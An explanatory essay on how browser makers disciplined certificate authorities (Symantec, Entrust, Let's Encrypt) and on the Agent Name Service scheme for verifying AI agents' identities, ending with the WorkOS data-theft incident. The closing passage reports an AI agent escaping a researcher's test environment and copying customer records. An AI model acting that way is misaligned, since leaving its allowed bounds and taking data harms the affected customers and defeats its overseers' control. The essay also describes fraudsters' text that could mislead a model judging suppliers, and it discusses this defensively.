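In September 2015 Google learned of an EV precertificate for google.com that it had not requested. SecurityWeek reports that Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. The precertificate was in the Certificate Transparency logs because Chrome had required logging for new EV certificates since January.

Symantec said its staff had made the certificate for testing. It reported 23 such certificates, covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google found several more by searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec investigated again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

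Most of these test certificates were probably harmless. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. But the practice had gone on since 2009, and Symantec employees had access to the private keys for certificates in other companies' names. Google was most troubled that Symantec could not work out the size of the problem even after an audit. It required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016 but left the company in the root store.

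### Partners that nobody supervised

On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's mailing list drew attention to additional questionable Symantec certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company that acted as a registration authority for Symantec. CrossCert could issue certificates in Symantec's name as well as check applicants, and so could three companies in Latin America.

Mozilla's summary lists 127 confirmed cases of mis-issuance by CrossCert. Some certificates named domains that CrossCert had not checked, and others had misspelt domains or "test" in place of a company's details. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the records of those overrides.

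Google soon spoke of at least 30,000 certificates, roughly the number the four partners had issued. There was no proof that most of them were false, but also no way to show they were sound. CrossCert had kept incomplete records of its phone calls to applicants, so Symantec couldn't confirm afterwards that the checks had taken place.

Symantec said it had relied on outside audits to supervise its partners. But to save money, CrossCert had asked its auditor to examine fewer of the Symantec roots it used. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, and a later audit found an insecure network and poorly trained staff issuing certificates. Certisur had never had an audit against the Forum's rules for web certificates. Companies pay the auditors who examine them, just as they pay CAs, so adding auditors had reproduced the same conflict of interest.

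Symantec closed the whole partner programme, which Mozilla called a swift and comprehensive response. Symantec also promised to recheck all of CrossCert's more than 10,000 certificates, but thought revoking every one would be disproportionate.

### Why removal took until 2018

Browser makers removed DigiNotar at once in 2011, and it went bankrupt. They couldn't remove Symantec at once because so many sites used its certificates. These made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015 and accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox in early 2017. The Firefox figure overstates the share of sites at risk because it counts busy sites many times.

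*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), a message to Mozilla's mailing list, reproduces Google's reasons for not removing Symantec suddenly. Sudden removal would have forced site owners to buy new certificates without time to compare CAs. Visitors would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them, and if only one browser had acted, they would have blamed that browser. Some sites also needed Symantec's old roots because old phones and other devices trusted few others.

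In March 2017 Google therefore proposed reducing the maximum age of Symantec certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine, over six Chrome releases. It also wanted to immediately stop showing the EV badge for them. After four months of argument with Symantec, Mozilla and website owners, Google settled on a different plan, in which another company would run new issuing systems for Symantec and Chrome would stop accepting certificates from the old systems in stages.

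| Chrome version | Release | Symantec certificates it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those that the old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Those from before June 2016, when Symantec did not have to log everything |
| 70 | October 2018 | Nearly all the rest from the old systems |

Mozilla had wanted the oldest certificates gone by December 2017. Google considered several earlier releases and rejected them because many companies don't change their systems around the end of the year. Markham explained that if Mozilla acted first, Firefox alone would bear the risk of broken sites. Mozilla eventually planned to remove the certificates at about the same time as Google.

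Symantec chose DigiCert to run the new systems, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Customers could stay with the same brands if they replaced their certificates. Just over three years passed between the first discovery and the final removal, and for most of that time browsers still accepted certificates from systems that Google no longer trusted.

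### Entrust and a missing link

The CA Entrust lost its place as a trusted issuer in 2024 over a much smaller error. In March, a member of Google's root programme, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that Entrust's EV certificates lacked the link to the document describing how Entrust works that the EV guidelines required. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the number of faulty certificates at about 26,668.

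The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them. Instead, it kept issuing certificates with the same fault, arguing that the rules were ambiguous and that the missing link harmed nobody. It also proposed changing the guidelines to make the link optional. After an angry response on Mozilla's forums, it corrected new certificates on 18 March and started asking customers to replace the old ones.

Customers were slow to replace their certificates. Van Brouwershaven, an Entrust employee, writes in the incident report *Entrust* (2024) that many had to do this by hand and that some had frozen their systems for the end of the quarter or Easter. Entrust gave extra time to banks, payment networks, airlines and government agencies. By 1 May, 44 days after it fixed the fault, just over 55% of the certificates had been withdrawn or had expired.

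Later in May, 8,580 of the certificates were still in use. A reader called Wayne sorted them by owner and found that JPMorgan Chase had 2,798, Delta Air Lines 1,684 and Bank of America 1,446. Together, the three held more than two thirds of the total. Entrust had good reason to avoid disrupting banks and airlines, but it also would not have wanted to lose these customers.

Entrust was also late in revoking 1,176 certificates with another faulty field, and it declined to revoke 6,008 that had a misplaced piece of text and so didn't match its published procedures. In 2020, after it was slow to revoke certificates that gave a customer's state as "NA", Entrust had promised to meet the deadlines or explain why it couldn't.

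Mozilla initially said it was not considering removal. Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's root store, then asked Entrust to explain by 7 June how it would regain trust. Google announced its decision on 27 June. The Chrome team's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. It says that a CA must offer Chrome's users enough value to outweigh the risk of trusting it, and that Entrust no longer did. A month later, Wilson wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024) that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

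Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events had "no security implications". He had a point, since no attacker could have used the missing link to impersonate anyone. Forcing a bank to replace thousands of certificates within five days could easily cause more harm than the fault. But Entrust had agreed to the rules and knowingly kept breaking one. The incident was also a low-stakes test of what would happen in a real emergency. A CA that can't withdraw 26,668 certificates in two months because of holidays and manual work would be just as slow if someone had stolen the keys.

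Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates issued before 12 November 2024 until they expired, and Mozilla chose 30 November as its cut-off. Existing customers therefore did not have to switch to another CA until their next renewal. A dishonest CA might backdate its certificates to avoid such a deadline, so Chrome relied on the timestamps from the public logs.

Entrust arranged to check applicants for another CA, SSL.com, which would control the domain checks, issuance and revocation. In January 2025 Sectigo announced that it was buying Entrust's public certificate business. Chrome also stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary after 31 July 2025, with Google again citing repeated compliance failures.

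### How removal became easier

| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Certificates without proper checks; unsupervised partners | Late revocation after minor errors; broken promises |
| Evidence that an attacker benefited | None published | None published |
| From Google's final decision to the first cut-off | About four months | About four and a half months |
| Existing certificates | Owners had to replace them | Valid until they expired |
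| What happened to the business | Sold to DigiCert | Sold to Sectigo |

Symantec's faults were more serious than Entrust's, yet it received more chances. It was much larger, and the browser makers had never removed a CA of that size. Certificates also lasted longer in 2017, so waiting for Symantec's to expire would have left users exposed for up to three years. By 2024 the limit on certificate lifetimes was 398 days, and Entrust's last accepted certificates were due to expire by the end of 2025.

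The threat of removal is therefore more credible now, and browser makers can use it for smaller offences. It may also have changed how CAs treat deadlines, though two or three cases are too few to tell. Late revocation was still common enough for Mozilla (2024) to list it among planned policy changes that October.

### Let's Encrypt and free certificates

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free. A non-profit organisation runs it on donations and corporate sponsorship, including from browser makers and hosting companies. These sponsors benefit when more of the web is encrypted. Each extra certificate costs Let's Encrypt a little and brings in nothing, so it loses no income by turning an applicant away.

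Free certificates were possible because software does nearly all the work. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain and installs the result, with no staff involved at either end. Let's Encrypt offers only DV because checking a company's legal identity would require staff.

The old system had left most of the web without encryption. In a 2010 survey by Vratonjic and colleagues, about 65% of the top million sites offered no secure version. Among the secure sites whose certificates had verifiable signatures, only 16% would have opened without a warning. Vratonjic and colleagues blamed the cost of certificates and the difficulty of managing them, and Let's Encrypt addressed both. By 2024 it had issued just over half of the certificates in Tehrani and colleagues' survey of popular domains.

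Critics object that Let's Encrypt also made fraud easier, and in the PhiShark2026 dataset its certificates were more common on phishing sites than on benign ones. A free certificate suits someone who sets up many sites and expects to lose each within days.

Let's Encrypt replies that a DV certificate confirms only control of a domain, which a phisher with a lookalike address does have. It has also argued that CAs are poorly placed to police websites, because they see the domain name but not what the owner later puts on the page. Browser makers can inspect the page itself and warn visitors.

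This reply is right about what DV means, and the weakness existed before Let's Encrypt. In the 2010 survey, 61% of the certificates that worked without a warning were already DV, and commercial CAs had sold most of them. The critics have a stronger case about what people believed. Few users understood the padlock, so giving it to almost every site made it more misleading. Chrome dealt with that problem by removing the padlock, without making certificates harder to get.

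Changing who pays issuers doesn't remove every reason to delay revoking certificates. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a software fault had affected about 3 million of its certificates. It revoked more than half of them by the deadline but left over a million in place, because their owners hadn't replaced them and revoking them would have caused warnings on many sites. Let's Encrypt charges no fees, so its main concern was probably the disruption to visitors. Entrust may have shared that concern in addition to its commercial one.

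The size of Let's Encrypt is also a problem. Browser makers struggled to remove Symantec, which had 30% of the market, and by some measurements Let's Encrypt has a larger share than Symantec ever had. Automation would make leaving easier, since many site owners could switch CAs by changing a setting, but other CAs would have to handle a sudden rush of applications.

### When discipline works

The threat of removal from the root store restrains CAs more than their customers do, but it works only if outsiders can find out what a CA has done. DigiNotar kept its break-in quiet for more than a month. Private audits missed or tolerated many of Symantec's failings, but Symantec couldn't minimise its errors once Google could search the logs. Entrust had to post weekly figures on a public website, where readers checked them.

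Someone also has to be able to punish a CA without consulting its customers. Site owners had little reason to leave Symantec while its certificates still worked. Once Chrome set a date to stop trusting those certificates, every site owner using them had to replace them, and no CA in that position could survive by finding less demanding customers. Only a few root programmes matter, so they could agree on roughly the same dates.

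Site owners also need other CAs to switch to. Dozens of CAs sell certificates that do the same job, so Entrust's customers could replace it without changing anything their visitors would see. If a company had depended on one CA for something no other could provide, removing that CA would have hurt the company as much as the CA, and browser makers would have hesitated longer.

Critics object that this arrangement gives a handful of browser makers power over the whole industry, and the Symantec case supports them. Google first put its plan through the public process it uses for changes to the web, then skipped the final approval step and called the matter a "product-level decision". It also exempted a few independently run CAs beneath Symantec's roots. According to Mozilla, Google and Apple were the only companies still running CAs under Symantec's programme for large customers by April 2017.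 The exemption had a sensible basis, since those CAs had their own audits, but Google had an interest in the case it was deciding.

Google also runs its own CA, so it judges its competitors. A CA that is removed from a browser's trusted list has no court within the system to appeal to. The EU's rules on qualified certificates limit browser makers' power over identity claims but leave them in charge of ordinary certificates.

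So far, browser makers have more often been too patient with CAs than abused their power to remove them. Google and Mozilla published their reasons, let the CAs respond and waited years before acting. Removing a CA without good cause would break honest sites and drive users to other browsers, so each browser maker has some reason for restraint. That reason is weaker with a small CA such as Fina or NetLock, because few users would notice if the sites using its certificates stopped working.

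## Agent Name Service: certificates, verification tiers and a log for AI agents

When one company's AI agent contacts another's, nobody may be watching to notice an odd address. Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant to let the agents' software check who is at the other end, using domain names, certificates and a transparency log. Nearly all the parts of ANS come from the web, but fewer organisations run them, and under looser rules.

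The idea for ANS came from a group working on agent security at OWASP, a non-profit for software security. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) proposed a public directory where agents could find one another, under names modelled on the domain name system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hosting and certificates, helped redesign the scheme around real domains. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026), an April draft that expired on 15 October, set out the new version. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched ANS as one of them, with a specification in seven documents.

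Those documents are still changing. All seven are at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of French press coverage. The Linux Foundation announced that the specification was "now formalized", but Agent Name Service's website still describes the documents as drafts under active development. The April draft explains in more detail how the system works, but the November documents loosen some of its requirements.

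### Registering a supplier's agent

Courtney and colleagues use the example of a payment agent that receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Suppose the real supplier owns supplier.example and runs its agent at invoices.supplier.example. Under the April draft, it would register the agent in these steps:

1. The supplier sends a registration authority (RA) the agent's domain name, a version number such as 1.0.0, at least one address where other software can reach the agent, and a public key. The matching private key stays with the supplier.
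2. The RA checks that the supplier controls the domain, with the automated method that CAs use for DV certificates.
3. The RA gets a server certificate for invoices.supplier.example from a public CA, or accepts one that the supplier already has.
4. The RA gets a second certificate, the identity certificate, from a private CA that browsers don't trust. It contains both the version and the domain, in the form ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.example.
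5. The RA signs a record of the registration, which includes fingerprints (hashes) of both certificates, and submits it to the log. The draft calls this the point of no return, because nobody can change the entry afterwards.
6. The supplier adds a few DNS records that the RA has drafted. One contains connection details, one links to the log entry, and another can hold the fingerprint of the server certificate.

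The scheme needs two certificates because the CA/Browser Forum's rules don't let public CAs put a name beginning with ans:// in a website certificate. The domain also stays the same for years, while the version is supposed to change with every software update. Each update therefore needs a new registration, which developers can make with a single command. To undo a faulty update, the supplier has to register the old code again under a new version number.

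The payment agent, as the caller, presents its identity certificate so the supplier can identify it. The supplier's agent presents its server certificate, and the payment agent compares that certificate's fingerprint with the one in the log to confirm which registration it belongs to.

According to Le Fil IA, the identity certificate is optional in the November documents. This is a big change from GoDaddy's earlier design document, *Agent Name Service*, which dismissed a registry without identity certificates as merely "a verified agent directory". The change probably matters little to someone paying a supplier, since the log still records the version. But a supplier that receives calls from agents without identity certificates will need another way to recognise them.

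### Paying the right supplier

The payment agent can check the server certificate, the fingerprint in DNS and the log entry before it sends $50,000. These checks protect it against different problems.

| What goes wrong | Server certificate | Fingerprint in DNS | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone diverts the connection but has no certificate for the supplier's domain | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
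| Someone diverts the connection and has a certificate that a careless CA issued for the domain | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A fraudster uses a look-alike domain and has not registered an agent there | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the payment agent insists on an entry |
| A fraudster registers an agent at a look-alike domain | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The supplier changes its software without registering a new version | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
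| Someone tricks the real agent into giving the wrong bank details | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Courtney and colleagues use the example of a look-alike domain to explain why agents need ANS. A fraudster who owns payments-supplier.example can get a valid DV certificate for it. But because he controls the domain, he can also pass the RA's domain check and get a genuine server certificate, identity certificate and log entry.

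The *Agent Name Service* design document accepts that domain control doesn't prove which organisation is behind an agent, but argues that an impostor "starts cold" because the real supplier's log entries and payment history belong to a different domain. This helps if the payment agent has paid the real supplier before, or if it treats a week-old registration as a reason to wait. It doesn't help much with a first payment to a supplier that has only just registered.

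A company can stop this fraud more simply by keeping its suppliers' domains on file and having the payment agent refuse any domain that doesn't match exactly. payments-supplier.example would fail that check no matter how many certificates it had. ANS makes the check more reliable, because a careless CA can no longer help an attacker impersonate the domain on file. But the company still has to record the right domain. If it copies the domain from the fraudster's email, ANS will confirm the fraudster's domain.

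Many small suppliers will have a further problem because they don't run their own agents. If a hosting company runs the invoicing agent at supplier-invoicing.platform.example.com, the RA's check proves only that the hosting company controls the domain. The supplier can add a signed statement that authorises the hosting company to register on its behalf, but the payment agent has to look for that statement and decide whether to trust whoever signed it.

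Domains also change hands. The April draft requires the RA to repeat the domain check at every renewal and new version, and to revoke the old registration if a different operator registers an agent at the same address. This would deal with a seller who keeps a valid certificate after selling a domain. But it could also help someone who hijacks the supplier's DNS. If the hijacker controls the DNS long enough to pass the check and the RA treats him as the new operator, the rules would require the RA to revoke the real agent's registration and leave his in place.

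### Version numbers without proof

ANS is also supposed to help when a genuine supplier changes its software. The design document describes a supplier that passes a security audit on Tuesday and updates its AI model on Wednesday. Its web certificate stays valid, so when transactions go wrong on Thursday, nobody can tell which version was running. If the supplier registers Wednesday's update, the log will show when the new version arrived.

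But the supplier picks the version number, and according to the design document, the number has no cryptographic link to the running code. A supplier that hides an update or forgets to register it keeps its old entry and passes every check. If its agent relies on a model from another company, that model might change without the supplier knowing. The log entry is a dated statement by the supplier that could help in a later dispute. Courtney and colleagues leave it to future work to prove what is actually running, for example with hardware that can attest to the code inside it.

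GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer has made a stronger claim in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune. Sine writes that ANS lets every business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The design document contradicts this. Sine also imagines a supplier that buys the agent its customers use for purchasing, keeps the software and domain name the same, and nudges the agent towards its own products. ANS would reveal the sale if the domain's registered owner changed. But if the supplier bought the company that owned the domain, the registered owner could stay the same and the log might show nothing unusual.

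Sine adds that ANS would let agents confirm what other agents are authorised to do. According to the project's website, however, the applications that use ANS decide what an agent may do. Le Fil IA reports that the current documents also exclude delegation, where a person or company passes authority to an agent. The supplier might therefore know exactly which agent had placed an order without knowing whether anyone had allowed it to.

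### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The April draft has names for three amounts of checking:

| Tier | What the verifier checked |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would |
| Silver | The server certificate and its fingerprint in DNS |
| Gold | The server certificate, its fingerprint in DNS and the log entry |

The fingerprint check uses a method called DANE. It works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of signatures that shows whether anyone has tampered with DNS records. Without DNSSEC the verifier has to ignore the fingerprint, so the agent can't get past Bronze. The RA warns the applicant but registers the agent anyway.

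DV, OV and EV describe how thoroughly a CA vetted the applicant before issuing the certificate, whereas Bronze, Silver and Gold describe which checks the verifier made afterwards. Two payment agents can therefore reach different tiers for the same supplier on the same day. A bank with an EV certificate reaches only Bronze if the verifier checks only the certificate, while the fraudster at payments-supplier.example can reach Gold with a free DV certificate. The sample log entry in the draft belongs to an agent with a DV server certificate and full DNSSEC, which is all the Gold check requires.

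The tier names could easily mislead people. A finance director who hears that a new supplier's agent is "Gold" will probably assume that somebody has investigated the supplier. The scheme also has a second scale that does grade applicants. Services called trust indexes would use the log and other sources to score each agent, and an OV or EV certificate would raise the agent's identity grade from Basic to Verified or Premium. An agent could therefore be Gold on the first scale and Basic on the second.

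The tiers also depend on everyone adding the checks in the same order. GoDaddy's verification library for the programming language Rust checks the log entry and the certificate's fingerprint but treats DANE as optional, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. A program that makes these checks without DANE includes the log check, which Silver doesn't require, but skips the DANE check, which Silver does require, and the draft has no name for this combination.

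The November documents seem to place less emphasis on the verification tiers. According to Le Fil IA, an agent should confirm that the log contains the other agent's certificate, that the registration is still valid, and that the other agent holds the private key. The fingerprint in DNS is optional. The basic procedure now includes checking the log, which only the top tier required in the April draft. That is an improvement, because a verifier that performs only the Bronze checks learns no more than it would from an ordinary web certificate.

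### Which of EV's problems remain

The EV badge failed mainly because people didn't look at it. A program coded to compare two fingerprints before each payment will do so every time, so the Chrome experiment is poor evidence against ANS.

The trouble with names is harder to avoid. A program that accepts any certificate for "Stripe, Inc." would confuse the Kentucky company with the Delaware one, just as a person would. It needs a unique identifier to compare, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code assigned to one registered organisation. The Linux Foundation's June announcement said that ANS supported LEIs, and the April draft had an optional field for them. But Le Fil IA reports that the current specification marks LEI support as "Postponed". The identifiers the specification marks as active are did:web and did:key, which point to a domain or a cryptographic key and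 so reveal little about the company behind them.

Even the right LEI wouldn't show that the supplier is honest or able to deliver. ANS leaves that assessment to outside auditors and the trust indexes, which could use security audits, settlement rates and disputes. Some of that evidence may come from the supplier itself. In the draft's example, an agent lists a report from an outside auditor alongside an inventory of its software components, whose issuer is given as "self". If a trust index gave both equal weight, a supplier could easily inflate its rating with its own claims.

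Trust indexes could also repeat the history of online trust seals. According to the design document, agents with higher scores would rank higher in search results, so suppliers would have a commercial reason to raise their scores. If suppliers also pay the companies that score them, a lenient index could attract the suppliers that stricter ones turn away, as TRUSTe seems to have done. The design allows several indexes to compete, which would help if buyers chose between them but make the problem worse if suppliers did.

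Courtney and colleagues let the verifier choose a tier according to the risk of the transaction, but a company still has to turn that into a rule for its payment agent. It might allow orders under $100 with Bronze verification, and require a log entry, a domain on file and a person's approval for anything over $10,000. If the agent records "Silver" and sends the money regardless, the tier has no effect on the payment, much as the EV badge had little effect on what web users did.

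A rule that rejects unregistered agents is hard to apply on the open internet, for the same reason that a missing EV badge meant little. If only 1% of honest agents are registered, a missing registration raises the odds of fraud by about 1% at most, but if 99% are registered, it can multiply the odds by up to 100. But a large manufacturer can require all its suppliers to register, which makes a missing registration within that group immediately suspicious. ANS can also run as a private system shared by partner companies, and this may be where it is most useful at first.

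### Programs and language models

An AI agent usually combines ordinary code with a language model, and it matters which of them checks the certificate. Ordinary code can calculate the certificate's fingerprint, compare it with the one in the log and refuse the payment if they differ. It gives the same result every time, and nothing written on the supplier's website can change that result.

A language model told only to pay trustworthy suppliers may give weight to a page that displays a gold seal and the words "ANS verified". It would then be in much the same position as the people who judged Google's sign-in page by its design and overlooked the address. The model could be more consistent than a person, but its judgement would still depend on material that a fraudster can write.

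ANS gives applicants some space for such material. Each registration has a display name of up to 64 characters and an optional description of up to 150, and GoDaddy's registry searches both. A fraudster could call an agent "Supplier Ltd Verified Invoicing" and wait for a model to choose it from the results. The company called "Identity Verified" exploited the EV badge in a similar way.

It is safer to have ordinary code, not the model, decide whether a payment goes through. The model can find the invoice and prepare the payment, but the code checks the domain, the certificate and the log entry, and the model cannot override it. Dynamic's *GoDaddy ANS*, a guide from a company that makes payment software, describes part of this arrangement. The recipient looks up the other agent's name, validates its certificate against the log, and only then accepts its signature on a payment. The code should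 also get the supplier's domain from the paying company's own records. If the model supplies the domain, a persuasive email can mislead it into giving the wrong one, and the money can go to the wrong place even though every check passes.

### A log with one operator

Chrome accepts a web certificate only if it has timestamps from at least two log operators, so a dishonest CA can't hide a certificate with the help of a single log. ANS has no equivalent rule. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the same organisation may run both the RA and the log, and that anyone who compromised that organisation could forge entries "with no independent check".

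GoDaddy's own registry comes close to this arrangement. According to the registry's website, *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy's public CA signs server certificates and the log is at a GoDaddy address. For domains that customers hold with GoDaddy, the company confirms control through the customer's account instead of a DNS challenge. A break-in at GoDaddy could therefore affect several of the checks at once.

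The draft's main safeguard is to publish the log's root hash regularly on a shared ledger that neither the RA nor the log operator controls. Anyone could compare the root they received with the published one, which would expose an operator that rewrote old entries or showed people different versions of the log. The comparison would not expose a false registration that the operator added in the normal way, because the published root would cover that entry too. Someone would have to read the entry and know it was false.

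The second safeguard is to have one organisation register agents and another run the log. The protocol allows this, but Courtney and colleagues list a network of several RAs, under a body like the CA/Browser Forum, as future work. Until such a network exists, ANS also has no equivalent of a browser's root programme. In the draft, the developers' toolkit installs the root certificate of the first RA, and anyone who removes it can no longer check any identity certificates. Google could remove Symantec because site owners could switch to other CAs, but companies that have built their payments around a single RA would find it very hard to leave.

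### Who reads the entries

The payment agent needs to find the supplier's entry in the log each time it makes a payment, and the supplier needs to check the log for entries it never requested. Web browsers rarely look up a site's entry, since they rely on timestamps. ANS calls for more checking by verifiers, but an extra fraction of a second is acceptable when a program is about to move $50,000.

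The supplier has good reason to watch for false registrations under its own domain. Anyone can read the log without a login, so the supplier can follow new entries itself or rely on a service that does. But new versions could cause a flood of alerts like the one that overwhelmed Cloudflare. An agent updated every working day will add about 250 entries a year. The supplier should have its own list of releases, so a program can check the log against it and report only the entries that don't match. Without such a list, an attacker's version 4.2.7 will look like another routine update.

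No one is as clearly responsible for spotting look-alike names. The supplier's monitor won't report payments-supplier.example unless it also searches for similar names, and the fraudster's entry doesn't break any rules. On the web, people with no stake in 1.1.1.1 found Fina's mistakes because test certificates in strange names looked wrong. A volunteer would be much less likely to notice an entry with a plausible domain and version number.

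ANS adds another kind of monitor, which compares an agent's current DNS records and published description with what the log recorded at registration. The draft sets a target of detecting DNS changes within 24 hours. This could catch an intruder who redirects customers to his own server. The monitor can only report a mismatch, and the RA must have reports from more than one monitor and confirm the mismatch before it suspends the listing. This protects suppliers from malicious reports but leaves a hijacked agent listed for longer. The monitor doesn't examine the agent's code, so it wouldn't detect an unannounced change of model.

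### When the log doesn't answer

If the payment agent can't reach the log, the April draft lets it fall back to the server certificate and the fingerprint in DNS, and record that it did so. This is soft-fail again, and a thief who has diverted the connection can also block the log. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the payment agent then has only the server certificate to rely on.

The fraudster with the look-alike domain controls the DNS record that contains the log's address, so he could enter a server that never answers and might not have to block anything. A careful verifier would accept only the addresses of logs it already trusts and treat any other address as a failed check. A verifier that followed the link might treat the log as down and pay him on the basis of a DV certificate.

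Hard-fail is more practical for a payment than for a website. The hotel guest needed her login page at once, but a $50,000 invoice can usually wait until the log is working again. A record of the downgrade helps only if someone reads it before the payment is made. During an outage, a company could let small purchases continue and hold the large ones.

The agent can also keep a signed receipt from the log and show it to the verifier, which then doesn't need to contact the log. The receipt proves that the agent was registered, but not that the registration is still valid, so the November documents add a status token that expires quickly. According to Le Fil IA, a revoked agent may still pass the offline check for up to 2 hours and 10 minutes.

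A two-hour delay is much better than the day and a half that Firefox may need to receive notice of a stolen key. It could still be too slow for agents, because a thief with a working key can send thousands of automated requests in that time. For large payments, the verifier should query the log directly.

### Certificates outside the Forum's rules

A private CA issues the identity certificates, because no public CA could issue a certificate with such a name. The CA/Browser Forum's limits on certificate lifetimes therefore don't apply to them, and the private CA can choose lifetimes that browsers would reject.

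The sample registration in the draft expires 214 days after issue, two weeks beyond the current limit for website certificates. An agent that gets frequent updates will replace its identity certificate much sooner, since each version needs a new one. Neglected agents are more worrying, because an agent that nobody has updated for months will keep the same certificate for the whole period, and its owner is the least likely to notice a stolen key.

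A long lifetime would matter less if every verifier checked the registration's current status. On the web, CAs and browser makers turned to short lifetimes because they couldn't rely on status checks. ANS should adopt the web's lifetime limits even though it doesn't have to, especially while its fallback lets verifiers skip the log.

The Forum's other rules don't bind the private CA either. According to the design document, outsiders can audit the practices of a CA that serves the public, while a company that runs ANS internally sets its own policy. Setting its own policy is reasonable for a company that bears the consequences of its own mistakes. For a public CA, the option of an outside audit is a weaker check than the Forum's regime, under which a great deal still went undetected at Symantec.

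### GoDaddy's interest in domain names

GoDaddy sells domain names, and ANS gives every agent an identity that depends on a domain name. In the full title of *Every Agent Needs a Name*, CircleID, a trade publication for the domain industry, adds that the industry "Would Like to Sell It". TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports that GoDaddy expects people to create a billion AI agents within three years. Another domain company is behind a competing scheme, DNSid.

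ANS wouldn't necessarily lead to a domain sale for each agent, because the owner of supplier.example can name any number of agents under that domain. The design document says that an agent's own domain should count as better evidence of identity than a hosting platform's, and recommends that trust scores reflect the difference. This is technically right, because a hosting company's domain doesn't identify the supplier. But it also puts more pressure on small businesses that use a hosting company's domain to buy their own, which GoDaddy sells.

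Domain names are still a sensible foundation because they are unique worldwide, most businesses already have one, and software everywhere can look them up. A new naming system would have to build all of that first, and its operator would have commercial interests too.

Sine argues that without an open standard, there will be a patchwork of private systems, and each large company's agents will work best with its preferred shops and payment firms. An open standard would let a small supplier prove its identity to any of these agents. GoDaddy promises that anyone can verify an agent "without depending on us". The Linux Foundation hosts the project, and a technical steering committee develops the specification in public, so GoDaddy can't simply change it to suit itself. Eleven organisations support the project, and CircleID names Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them.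 Their support makes it harder to dismiss ANS as one registrar's sales plan, although DigiCert sells certificates and Infoblox sells DNS services.

A neutral body can control the rules for a service without making the service itself neutral. The CA/Browser Forum wrote the rules for web certificates, but CAs became more careful because browser makers could remove them. ANS has a committee for its rules, but nobody has comparable power over the RA. Other companies are free to run their own RAs and logs, and if several did, GoDaddy's promise of independence would be much easier to believe.

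Who pays is also an open question. Courtney and colleagues leave fees, name allocation, disputes and control of the root CA to a future paper on governance. Automation makes basic registration cheap, as it did for Let's Encrypt, so a non-profit could plausibly offer it free. An RA paid per registration would have the same reason as any CA to avoid turning customers away.

### Early use

GoDaddy's registry website gives no count of registered agents, so adoption is hard to judge. The Linux Foundation points to two directories for finding agents: AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, which can verify ANS identities, and ANS Finder, which works with a separate discovery standard. These show that developers have connected their software to ANS, but not that companies rely on it for payments.

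The software is also young. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found that the reference implementation contained mock cryptography for demonstration, which imitates the steps of a check without providing the security. The finding may concern older code, since GoDaddy had started a new implementation on 6 May that includes a registry, a log and an offline verifier. In mid-June, Ecosyste.ms recorded two stars for the new implementation and two copies by other developers, but it was only five weeks old, and the project has since moved elsewhere on GitHub.

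ANS will also need to become much larger to match GoDaddy's forecast. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an RA, or nearly 9 million a year if it ran continuously. Registering a billion agents within three years would take about 38,000 an hour, even if none had a software update.

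## DNSid and signed web requests: finding who answers for an agent

On 30 October 2026 an intruder used an internal tool for sales staff to copy many customer records from WorkOS, which makes login software for other companies. The company's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported signs of an AI-assisted attack framework and linked to security firms' reports on hostile groups that use one called ARTEX. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) said instead that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX and had not meant the agent to contact WorkOS.

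WorkOS did not trace the agent to its owner. The researcher came forward after reading the first notice and supplied request details and timestamps, which an outside forensics firm matched to the company's logs. WorkOS also relied on the researcher's word that nobody else had received the data and all of it was gone. CircleID argues that the agent carried nothing to show who answered for it, and that ANS and a rival proposal, DNSid, are both meant to solve this problem.

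### What a signature would have changed at WorkOS

An identity scheme probably wouldn't have kept the agent out. The tool's programming interface (API) was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. WorkOS dates the first access to 25 October. Nothing limited the number of requests, and an employee noticed the unusual activity only after the bulk copying had ended. A system that accepted such a weak credential would be unlikely to have required a signature from the agent's owner, and an ordinary employee login would have stopped the agent just as well.

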